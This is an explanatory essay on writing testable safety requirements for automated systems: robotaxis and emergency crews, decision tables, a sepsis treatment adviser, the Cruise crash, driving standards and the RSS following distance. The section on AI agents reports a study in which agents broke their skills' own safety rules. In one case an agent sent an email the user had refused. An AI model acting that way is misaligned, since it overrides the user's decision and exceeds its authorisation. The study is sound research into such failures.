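Firefighters and police officers are bystanders with legal authority, and they often need other road users to do something unusual. A human driver understands a shout or a wave towards the kerb. In January 2023 a Cruise robotaxi drove towards hoses at a fire in San Francisco, and firefighters could stop it only by breaking a window. In December 2025 a Waymo car with passengers drove through a junction in Los Angeles where police were arresting a man who lay on the ground. In both cases the car could physically use the road, and the reason to keep off it was what the people there were doing.

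Developers tend to assume that emergency crews will deal with a driverless car that gets in the way. For that to work, a firefighter has to know whom to call, get an answer and have time to spare. The assumption failed during the San Francisco power cut, when dispatchers spent hours on the phone to Waymo. Crews, who never asked for these vehicles, also have to learn a separate procedure for each company.

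In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on this point for new UN rules on automated driving. A UN forum adopted the rules in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, would have automated systems detect and respond to the instructions of "road safety agents". Manufacturers could also use other means, such as remote staff or letting the agent drive the car. Remote staff have to be free, and a police officer who drives the car away has to be able to get in and leave her other work. A car that recognises gestures needs neither remote staff nor an officer to drive it, but its developers must specify which gestures count and who may give them. A company would be wise to provide at least two of these options, since a large emergency can occupy both the remote staff and the police.

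### Turning assumptions about people into testable claims

An engineer can apply one procedure to all three roles. First, she goes through the specification and marks every place where the system is safe only because a person does something. Words such as "alert", "confirm", "advise" and "hand over" are good signs of such places. Next, she rewrites each assumption as a claim that could turn out to be false, with a number and the conditions under which it should hold. She then chooses a measure, and decides in advance what the company will do if the claim fails. The numbers in this table are illustrations:

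| Role | Claim | Measure | Response if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | At least 99% of drivers take over within 10 seconds and keep their lane for the next 40 | Logged takeovers, including the slowest, grouped by what the driver was doing | Lower the speed limit of the system or issue the demand earlier |
| User, with the system | Doctors reject at least 90% of dangerous recommendations | Simulated cases with deliberate errors | Have doctors record their own view first, or block the most dangerous recommendations |
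| User, without the system | Doctors find as many adenomas unaided as before the system arrived | Detection rate on regular days without it | Schedule more unaided days, and stop relying on unaided work as the fallback |
| Bystander | At most 5% of pedestrians step out at short notice | Monthly share in the fleet's recordings, by district | Approach crossings more slowly |
| Emergency crew | A crew can move a stopped car within two minutes | Unannounced drills with local crews | Add a manual release, or keep the fleet away from emergencies |

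Measurements of how people respond have to include the conditions in which they will need to act. For the 737 MAX, that meant a simulator session with the failed sensor and all the warnings it triggers. For a driver, it means an ordinary drive after weeks of uneventful use, which a one-hour experiment cannot reproduce. Deliberate errors belong in training and simulation because, as Bainbridge warned, operators who meet artificial failures in the live system will stop trusting it.

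Some assumptions about what people will do are hard to test. Dangerous recommendations may be so rare that a hospital needs years to learn how often doctors catch them, and simulated cases can't fully replace real ones because doctors may recognise a test. If the engineer cannot find a practical measure, she should treat the assumption as false and redesign the system so that the person's failure does not lead directly to harm. This can be expensive, as when the redesign adds a second sensor or makes a car stop by itself. For some tasks no such redesign exists, and the company then has to decide whether to offer the function at all.

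## Finding the decisions that people used to make

When a company removes the person from a task, it can no longer assume that someone will deal with anything unusual, so it has to write requirements for how the machine should do so. Nobody has a list of what drivers deal with, for example, because they do most of it without thinking.

### What the person contributed

Suppose a delivery van blocks a car's lane, and a solid line that drivers may not cross separates the lane from oncoming traffic. A human driver looks for signs that the van will stay there, such as an open rear door. She waits for a gap and drives around the van, over the line. If an oncoming car appears sooner than she expected, she brakes and pulls back in. Her passenger only asked to go to the station, so she had to interpret the situation, decide when to make an exception to the rule and recover from her own misjudgement.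 Burton and colleagues mention crossing a solid line to avoid an obstacle as a case where it is unclear what engineers should specify, because other drivers would not expect a car to follow the rule strictly.

Other missing requirements concern how a machine may carry out a task. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated vehicle that has to move into the correct lane for its next turn. She derives the safety requirement that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². A learner driver told to "get into the left lane" would apply a similar limit without being asked. Khlaaf argues more broadly that a system can do exactly what people intended and still harm someone, so engineers have to look for hazards in the intended behaviour too.

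### Advice, supervised action and unsupervised action

Burton and colleagues describe delegation as a spectrum. At the lower end, a system does some or most of the reasoning and a person carries out the action. At the upper end, the system does both. Three points on this spectrum differ in what happens if the person does nothing, as an insulin pump shows:

| Level | If the person does nothing | Example | What the specification needs |
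|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The treatment stays as it is | The pump displays a rate and a nurse sets it | The information the nurse needs to judge the advice, including what the system could not take into account |
| Supervised action | The system's action goes ahead | The pump changes the rate while a nurse watches and can stop it | How long an error can continue before it does harm, compared with how fast the nurse responds |
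| Unsupervised action | The action goes ahead, and nobody is in a position to stop it | The pump adjusts the rate at night while the patient sleeps at home | A response to every situation, including faults and conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD) |

Hawkins and colleagues point out that a decision not to increase a patient's medication may also cause harm through delay. The level of delegation also affects the hardware. Burton and colleagues note that a car without a driver needs more reliable components, because nobody can simply switch the system off when a part fails.

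One system can operate at several levels of autonomy. A pump might make small changes by itself but only advise on large ones. Engineers should therefore assign a level to each decision separately and check after release whether that level still applies. If clinicians accept every recommendation, the pump is closer to acting unsupervised than to advising.

### From a scenario to a decision table

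Hawkins and colleagues give a procedure for finding these decisions. Engineers take a scenario from the list they made for the ODD, define where it starts and ends, and divide it into steps. They then look for understanding points, where the system needs a fact about its surroundings, and decision points, where it has to choose between courses of action. They phrase each needed fact as a yes-or-no question. They also mark the steps that involve something in the environment, including people and objects unrelated to the task.

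A scenario for the office robot might start when the robot leaves with a package and end when it reaches the right desk. One understanding point is whether there is an object in the planned path. At the decision point that follows, the robot can continue at the same speed, slow down, change its path, or stop and wait.

The engineers then combine what is really there, what the robot believes is there, and what it does:

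2 real states × 2 beliefs × 4 options = 16 combinations

Hawkins and colleagues work out the first nine, up to "continue" in the third row of this table. The other seven follow the same logic:

| Object in the path? | Robot believes there is one? | Continue | Slow down | Change path | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe | Possible obstruction |
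| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | Not possible | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Safe | Safe, with a delay | Not possible | Possible obstruction |
| No | Yes | Safe by luck | Safe, with a delay | Possible conflict on the new path | Possible obstruction |

The two collisions in the "continue" column look the same to an observer but need different repairs. In the first row, the robot had detected the object and kept going, so its decision rule is wrong. In the second, it had not detected the object, so the engineers should examine its sensors and perception software. The bottom row is easy to neglect because nothing is in the way. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and another vehicle may then hit it from behind.

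The engineers next consider how severe each outcome could be. A collision that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones, and a wet floor makes any collision worse because the robot can't brake as well. Finally, they write each hazardous scenario in a fixed form that gives the task, the state of the environment and the decision. For example, the robot is following its planned path, an object is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of this statement because it is only a possible cause. This seems right, since a requirement not to hit the object has to hold whatever the robot believes.

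### Cutting the table down

The entry "safe" for a robot that knows about the object and changes its path assumes that the new path is clear. To check this, the engineers need a second yes-or-no fact, and they might add a third, such as whether somebody is walking close behind. The number of combinations becomes

2³ × 2³ × 4 = 256

With ten such facts, the table for a single decision point has 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 4 entries, which is more than four million. Nobody will review a table that large, so engineers have to shorten it.

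The safest way is to leave out the beliefs at first. The result of a single step depends mainly on the real state and the action, so the engineers can begin with 2³ × 4 = 32 combinations, find the hazardous ones and restore the beliefs for those. Leaving out the beliefs can hide differences that matter later in a scenario. For example, a robot that slowed down because it detected the object can still stop a moment later, while one that slowed down for another reason probably won't.

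Another way to shrink the table is to consider only beliefs with at most one error. Each of the eight real states then has four beliefs instead of eight, which halves the table to 128 entries. If the robot gets each fact wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, it makes two or more errors in only about 0.03% of cases. But a dirty lens can hide both an object and the person beside it, and double errors may then be almost as common as single ones. Engineers should therefore keep the combinations of errors that a shared cause could produce.

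Before deleting a combination as "impossible", an engineer should first ask whether the system could take that action for an unrelated reason. Hawkins and colleagues mark "change path" as not possible for a robot that has not detected the object, presumably because the object gives it no reason to turn. The object gives it no reason to stop either, yet they keep the entry for stopping. The robot might stop because its battery is low, and it might also turn to avoid something else and hit the undetected object.

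The riskiest shortcut is to remove the column for the cautious option on the assumption that this option is always safe. This saves a quarter of the work, but the analysis then leaves out the people who would be hurt by an unnecessary stop or by a manoeuvre that engineers consider cautious. Engineers should record the reason for each deletion as a domain assumption, so that a colleague can restore what was deleted when the assumption turns out to be false.

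### The sepsis adviser

An engineer can fill in the outcomes for the office robot by thinking about them. This is much harder for the AI Clinician, which advises on fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment for septic shock. Doctors set a target for mean blood pressure, usually above 65 mmHg, and give fluid until it brings no further improvement, then add vasopressors if the pressure is still too low. Doctors now doubt that one target suits every patient.

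The AI Clinician turns this into a decision for each four-hour window. It uses 48 recorded variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends a dose level for each of the two treatments, either zero or one of four ranges based on past doses. This gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions and 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action. The system learned from the records of 17,083 patients, with a positive reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a negative one if not. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) present it as a demonstration that this kind of learning can produce useful recommendations from intensive care data.

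The formal version leaves out much of what doctors and nurses do. It considers only the patient's current state, so it treats a patient whose blood pressure has fallen all night the same as one whose pressure has risen, if their current values put them in the same state. It has no access to the physical examination. Nobody records the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath, so the recorded fluid balance can be wrong in ways a doctor would notice at the bedside. Burton and colleagues add that doctors tend to change doses gradually, which may be good for patients, but the system does so only if someone programs it to. The bedside nurse also makes part of the decision, because she controls both treatments and would presumably choose the exact dose within the recommended range.

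In a decision table, each of these omissions would be an understanding point, such as "Are the patient's legs swollen?" None of the AI Clinician's 750 states represents swelling, so the system cannot judge it at all, whereas the robot can judge an object, though sometimes wrongly. The AI Clinician's developers would first have to add swelling to the record.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that decisions about fluids and vasopressors strongly affect sepsis patients on average, but that sepsis is so complex that their effect on any one patient is largely unknowable. A specification can therefore state which treatments should do better across many patients, but nobody can label most combinations of doses as safe or harmful for a particular patient.

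### Why past records are a weak test

Tests of the AI Clinician on past records rely on the assumptions that any two patients in the same state are equivalent and that doctors' choices within a state vary at random. An invented example shows what can go wrong.

Suppose that 100 patients look the same in their records, but their doctors can see that 80 need fluid and 20 already have too much. The doctors give fluid to the 80, of whom 72 survive (90%), and withhold it from the 20, of whom 14 survive (70%). Because the patients who received fluid did better, a system that learns from the records recommends it for all 100. A test on the same records predicts that 90 would survive under this policy, compared with the 86 who survived under the doctors' care. But if fluid lowers the survival rate of the 20 overloaded patients to 50%, only 72 + 10 = 82 would survive, so the test would have ranked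 the worse policy first.

The records also contain few examples of some treatments. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time. The other 15% of decisions are spread over the 20 combinations that include vasopressors, an average of less than 1% each. Burton and colleagues observe that the AI Clinician generally recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than the patients received, so it often recommends treatments for which there is little evidence.

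Records that match the system's recommendations for a whole course of treatment are rarer still. If doctors agreed with the system half the time, only one patient in 262,144 (2¹⁸) would have received the recommended doses in all 18 windows of a three-day stay. The 17,083 records would probably contain no such patient. Statistical methods can combine partial matches, but they assume that the 750 states capture everything that matters.

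### Specifying only the clear errors

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried a more modest approach. They did not try to specify the best treatment. With the help of clinical experts, they defined four decisions that they considered obviously dangerous, and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them:

| Patient's condition | Decision counted as hazardous | Share of such cases in which doctors made it |
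|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

The AI Clinician recommended fewer of these hazardous decisions than doctors made in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 such decisions, the original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained system recommended 18,929.

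This method is useful because people can agree on clear errors even when they disagree about the best dose. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used six simulated patients with sepsis. In a pilot, other doctors showed 93% agreement with the study's ratings of recommendations as safe or unsafe.

But the table also gives reason to doubt the rules, because it is hard to believe that doctors made an obviously dangerous decision in more than half of all cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues suggest that some doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that some patients were dying and no longer receiving active treatment. They also mention patients with a particular kind of brain haemorrhage, for whom doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose. The rules left out these exceptions, which doctors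 knew about. We cannot tell from the records how many of the 21,489 decisions were errors and how many were justified exceptions.

The penalty also reduced the system's hazardous recommendations by only about 6%, since a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. Developers could block all four decisions, but that would also block the recommendation for the patient with the haemorrhage. A reasonable compromise is to block the recommendation and ask the doctor to decide, though this requires a doctor to be available.

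### What doctors add to the advice

Later experiments have studied doctors and the system together. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both treatments for patients described on a screen. Compared with prescriptions made without extra information, the fluid dose changed by an average of 90 mL per hour when doctors saw the AI Clinician's suggestion, and by 85 mL per hour when the suggestion came with a simple explanation. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice. Part of the decision therefore passes to an advisory system even when the doctor signs the prescription, and developers cannot assume that adding an explanation will reduce the system's influence.

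Doctors in that experiment could not examine patients. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a simulated ward with a nurse, a patient chart and a realistic mannequin. The simulation restores some of the information that the record leaves out, so it is a better setting for testing which bad recommendations a doctor would catch.

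*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) measures what doctors add to an AI system's advice. The study evaluated the system's recommendations for 6,928 patients with sepsis and found that they improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but were significantly worse in complex cases. It then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might conclude that it could connect such a system directly to the pumps, but doing so would remove the doctors' corrections in complex cases, where they matter most.

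### When nobody can take over

A system that acts alone needs its own plan for situations it cannot handle, which Hawkins and colleagues call a minimum risk strategy. Sometimes the system can return to its ODD, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again. A car can't change extreme weather, so it needs another response. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can switch to basic behaviours, such as turning its solar panels to the sun and listening for commands.

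The right response can depend on facts that the system does not know. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that an insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records might have to keep its current rate until the connection returns or a health professional acts. Elsewhere they list a pump that keeps its current rate while the patient's blood sugar rises as a hazardous scenario. Both entries are sensible, but if the connection fails while the patient's blood sugar is rising, the fallback leads to the hazardous scenario. The specification must limit how long the pump may hold its rate, and somebody has to be available when that time runs out.

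If the strategy includes handing control to a person, it must make clear who is in control at each moment. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people and systems can both act unexpectedly when this is unclear. An operator who does not understand what a system is doing may override it when it is behaving safely. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers who judge a risk acceptable often do not bear it themselves, so they should write down the basis for their judgement.

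### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

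Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, explained the second movement in a January 2024 report. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after such an impact. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

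Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the state a system should reach when it cannot continue its task. Pulling over is a good rule for most minor collisions, because other cars may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, but it is terrible if a person is under the car. A decision table with one fact (whether anyone is under the car or touching it) and two options (stay or pull over) has only eight rows. One of them describes this crash, but an engineer who assumed that pulling over is always the cautious choice would have deleted that row.

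The table also shows how sure the car should have been before it moved. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of moving in that case and L the expected harm of staying in the lane. Pulling over is better only if

p × H < L

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as the expected harm of standing in the lane, the car should move only if p, the probability that moving would drag someone, is below one in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify has no basis for assuming that p is that low.

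California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions. It estimated that with the old software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A written table of eight rows might have revealed the problem, which a few million miles of test driving probably would not have done.

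General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed the company in 2025 to work on driver assistance and automation for private cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was not the only reason.

Staying put is not always safe either, because the car may have stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire. A better requirement would be for the car to stay where it is after any collision until someone has checked that nobody is touching it, with listed exceptions for dangers such as trains and fire. That brings a person back into the decision. They would probably be working remotely, and would need a camera view under the car and enough time to look.

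### Undefined instructions for AI agents

AI agents that use software tools take over decisions from office workers, and developers usually write the limits on those decisions in ordinary language. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such limits work in *No Attack Required*. They studied "skills", which are packages of written instructions, often with small programs, that teach an agent a task such as managing documents or sending email. Many skills contain safety rules, such as requiring the agent to ask the user before deleting anything.

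On 7 March 2026 the researchers collected all 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, a program for running agents. They selected 402 that had explicit safety rules, could change something and handled sensitive data or credentials. They translated each rule into a forbidden pattern, such as a path from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between. A language model then wrote plausible user requests and varied them, while the researchers' software recorded what the agent did in an isolated environment. None of the requests contained hidden commands meant to trick the agent. The agent broke at least one of the skill's own rules in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9%).

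In one case, a skill required the agent to show a plan and ask for a "yes" before it sent an email. The agent showed the plan, and the user refused. The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already confirmed by supplying the subject and text. The skill did not define what counted as confirmation or what should happen after a refusal. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in words such as "verify", "sensitive" and "critical action". For example, an agent sometimes treated a software package's stated name as verification of its source. An office worker would have understood these words well enough, so nobody had needed to define them.

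Reading the rules more carefully would not have been enough. A separate language model judged all the rules well written in 46 of the 120 skills. Some failures also had other causes, including contradictory rules. For instance, one payment skill prohibited collecting sensitive personal data but required a name, email address and phone number to register a customer.

The researchers chose skills with risky functions and searched for failures, with up to 50 rounds of tests per skill and three runs of each request, so the 29.9% is not the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong. Some of the simulated users also made claims that the agent could not check, such as that a spouse had already agreed. The agent ran on a single language model, and others might behave differently. Still, the study shows that a rule can look clear and fail in normal use.

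A decision table helps here too. The fact is whether the user has confirmed, the agent has a belief about it, and the options are to send, ask again or cancel, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The dangerous one is an agent that wrongly believes it has confirmation and sends the email. For the robot, a camera can show whether an object is there. Here the engineer has to define what the fact is before anyone can check it. A testable rule might be:

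- The agent shows the recipient, subject and full text.
- It sends the email only if the user's next reply is "yes" or "send".
- Any other reply, or no reply within ten minutes, cancels the email.

The rule also has to specify who may confirm, for which actions and for how long. A worker knows without being told that a colleague's "go ahead" covers this invoice but not next month's, and that a stranger who claims to be the owner has no authority over the account, but an agent needs these limits in writing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised.

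Developers can enforce such a rule with ordinary software that blocks the email until the user presses a button, so safety no longer depends on how the agent interprets a sentence. The block has to cover every way of producing the same effect. Li and colleagues found a smart-home skill that protected its commands for switching devices on and off but left a more general command with the same effect unprotected. Requiring confirmation before any door unlocks, rather than before a particular command runs, also covers commands the developer did not anticipate.

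## Turning broad standards into rules that can be tested

The makers of an automated vehicle have to work with words that legislators chose, whereas the developers of an email agent can define "confirm" themselves. In British law, careless driving is driving below the standard expected of a "competent and careful driver". Courts don't need a precise definition of that phrase because they apply it after the event, to one driver and one set of facts. An engineer has to apply it in advance to every situation the vehicle may meet, so she needs rules specific enough for a test to show when the vehicle has broken one.

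### The legal standard in late 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, contains draft principles that set the minimum at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. The Department argues that this standard is already above that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk, and that nobody has defined a higher one.

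The ten draft principles describe how vehicles should behave. For example, they should respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and be predictable. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the Department still has to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports the draft but wants more guidance on applying it.

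The UN rules on automated driving set nearly the same standard. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements in June, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects them to take effect in January 2027. That fits a notice from the United Nations (2026), under which the draft regulation, received on 28 July, counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. (UN News had given roughly one month, which seems to be a mistake.)

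The UN guidance on interpreting the regulation is unfinished too, so for now manufacturers have to do most of the interpretation themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) reports that a working party was still reviewing the draft in September 2026 and that the official version is due for consideration in March 2027. It also summarises a British proposal that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, either by comparison with a reference driver or through a list of behaviours.

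### From a phrase to a rule

UN Regulation No. 157, on lane keeping, includes a reference driver as guidance for cases where another car cuts in. This is an imaginary person who needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the driver avoids a collision only if the gap is at least about 21 metres. An engineer can test a vehicle against that distance, but the model covers only a few motorway situations and doesn't include anything the driver might have done earlier, such as noticing the other car drifting towards the lane.

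Behaviours cover more of driving but are less exact. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have adapted the framework that examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. Both approaches still rely on somebody's judgement of what good driving looks like, and an engineer has to turn that judgement into requirements. She can do so in five steps, shown here for following another vehicle:

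| Step | Result for following another vehicle |
|---|---|
| Interpret the phrase | A careful driver can stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly |
| Choose measurable quantities | The gap, both speeds, the response time and the rates of braking |
| State the assumptions | How hard the vehicle ahead can brake, and how weakly the following one might |
| Set the order of priority | Keeping the gap matters more than arriving early, but less than avoiding an immediate collision |
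| Test on cases | A dry road, a wet road, a queue, a car that cuts in |

After the last step, she often has to return to the first. If a car cuts in and halves the gap, a rule applied literally would require the vehicle to brake hard to restore the gap at once, and a lorry close behind might then hit it. A careful driver would ease off and let the gap grow, so the rule needs to limit how quickly the vehicle restores it.

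Changing the wording of a principle doesn't replace these steps. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists is too weak, and that vehicles should take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek to" minimise it as the draft says. The stronger wording might influence a court or a minister, but an engineer can't test it either. The Highway Code is more useful to her because it advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more space at higher speeds. She can measure that distance, though she still has to decide what the vehicle should do when the lane is too narrow to allow it.

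### What requirement templates make clear

Hawkins and colleagues recommend writing each requirement in a fixed form that names the system and its response and, where necessary, the circumstances. The keywords show when a requirement applies. The examples here are partly theirs, with invented numbers:

| Keyword | When the requirement applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | The excavator shall not exceed its maximum tilting angle |
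| When | After a triggering event | When a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, the vehicle shall stop before it |
| If ... then | After an unwanted event, such as a failure | If the long-range sensors fail, then the shuttle shall slow to 15 km/h |
| While | For as long as a state lasts | While passengers are standing, the shuttle shall brake at no more than 2 m/s² |
| Where | Only in systems with a certain feature | Where the vehicle has a loudspeaker, it shall announce that it is about to move off |

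Engineers can combine the keywords. One of the guidance's examples uses "while" and "when" to require a moving robot to give an audible warning whenever a person is present. This form removes some grammatical ambiguity by making clear that the requirement doesn't apply to a stationary robot. It leaves unclear whether a person behind a glass wall is "present", how near the person must be, and whether the robot should beep once or continuously. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend a project dictionary or an ontology that defines each term and covers everything named in the operational design domain (ODD).

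A requirement can fit a template and still be untestable. One example is that the alarms of an insulin pump shall not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses. To test this, someone has to decide which alarms are unnecessary, perhaps by having nurses classify a month of alarms, and then set a limit per shift. The excavator's requirement, a maximum angle, is much easier to test because an instrument can measure it. But the angle at which an excavator topples depends on the ground and the load in the bucket, so a fixed maximum may be wrong on soft soil.

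The templates don't reveal conflicts between requirements either. The earlier requirements to stand still for a pedestrian and to move aside for an ambulance both fit the "while" form, yet they contradict each other. The templates also don't show whether a requirement is strict enough. Both problems require reasoning about quantities and priorities.

### The safe following distance

One requirement in the York guidance is that a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. Hawkins and colleagues define it by how the whole car behaves, as seen from outside, and leave the brakes to a later design stage. An engineer can turn "enough" into a number using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017.

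The rule imagines the worst case within stated limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may still be accelerating in that moment, and then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. The symbols are:

- d: the smallest safe gap, in metres
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ: the response time of the rear car
- a: the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
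- b_min: the weakest braking that the rear car will apply after responding
- b_max: the hardest braking of the front car

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) to stop. The front car, which has been braking from the start, stops after v_f² / (2b_max). The gap has to make up the difference:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

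If the result is negative, d is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, the acceleration during it is at most 3 m/s², the rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s² and the front car at no more than 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.375 + 21.5² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres

The Highway Code's two-second gap would be 40 metres at this speed. That is almost the same distance, but in this worst case the rear car would hit the front one at about 18 km/h after the front car had stopped.

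The formula is exact, but its inputs are assumptions about the world, part of D in Zave and Jackson's entailment. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is icy in places, the distance rises to 62.4 metres. If the response time is instead one second rather than half a second, the distance is 62.6 metres. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs 68.2 metres. The rule does not cover this case because it assumes that no car can brake harder than b_max.

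The assumptions can also be too cautious. Braking at 3 m/s² corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.31, while the front car needs more than 0.8 to brake at 8 m/s². If both cars are on the same slippery surface and the front car is also limited to 3 m/s², a gap of 20.8 metres is enough. The larger gap protects against a front car that still has grip while the rear one is on ice, which can happen but is uncommon. Engineers have to decide whether to assume this on every wet road. If they do, their cars will leave long gaps that other drivers will cut into.

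RSS handles cut-ins by assigning responsibility. A driver who cuts in too closely breaks a separate rule, and the rear car only has to respond properly from then on. A car can therefore follow every rule and still be in a collision that someone else caused. This is a sensible way to divide duties among drivers, but a regulator who wants fewer injuries also has to ask how often such collisions happen.

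Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to document and validate the assumptions behind the distance. A 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, helps by listing the kinds of assumption that such models must make about other road users. It lets the developer or regulator choose the values, so two manufacturers could both comply and keep very different distances.

### Crossing a solid line

Keeping a safe distance is a single rule for a common situation. It is harder to write a rule for a delivery van blocking a lane beside a solid line, because a good driver has to make an exception and cross the line, and a car that never makes exceptions could be hit from behind, as Burton and colleagues note.

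British traffic rules already supply some of the detail that a testable rule needs. The Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line on her side, if it is necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road-maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Encoding the rule as "never cross a solid line" would therefore get the law wrong. But the exception still relies on a human reader to interpret it. Taken literally, "stationary vehicle" excludes a fallen tree, which most drivers would go around, and includes the cars queuing at a red light, which nobody should pass on the wrong side of the road.

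The word "safe" needs numbers again. Suppose that passing the van takes six seconds and 30 metres, and that oncoming traffic travels at up to 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. The road ahead must then be clear for

30 + 16.7 × 6 ≈ 130 metres

with a margin on top. If the van hides part of the road and the car can see only 90 metres, it may not go, however long it has waited. Its specification then needs another option, such as edging out for a better view or asking remote staff for advice. Principle 10 of the British draft requires designers to take account of the territory, so a company that operates in several countries has to check the exception separately in each.

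### Traffic law in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. The operator G means "always", and F with a range of seconds means "at some point within that range". An engineer might first write the rule for the solid line as

G (over → blocked ∧ clear)

In words, whenever the car is over the line, a stationary vehicle must be blocking its lane and the road ahead must be clear for 130 metres. This formula contains an error that the English sentence hides. A car that sets off correctly breaks the rule two seconds later if an oncoming car comes within 130 metres, even though it is nearly past the van. The condition should apply only at the moment of setting off, and a second formula should require the car to return to its own lane within, say, eight seconds:

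G (start → blocked ∧ clear)

G (start → F[0,8] back)

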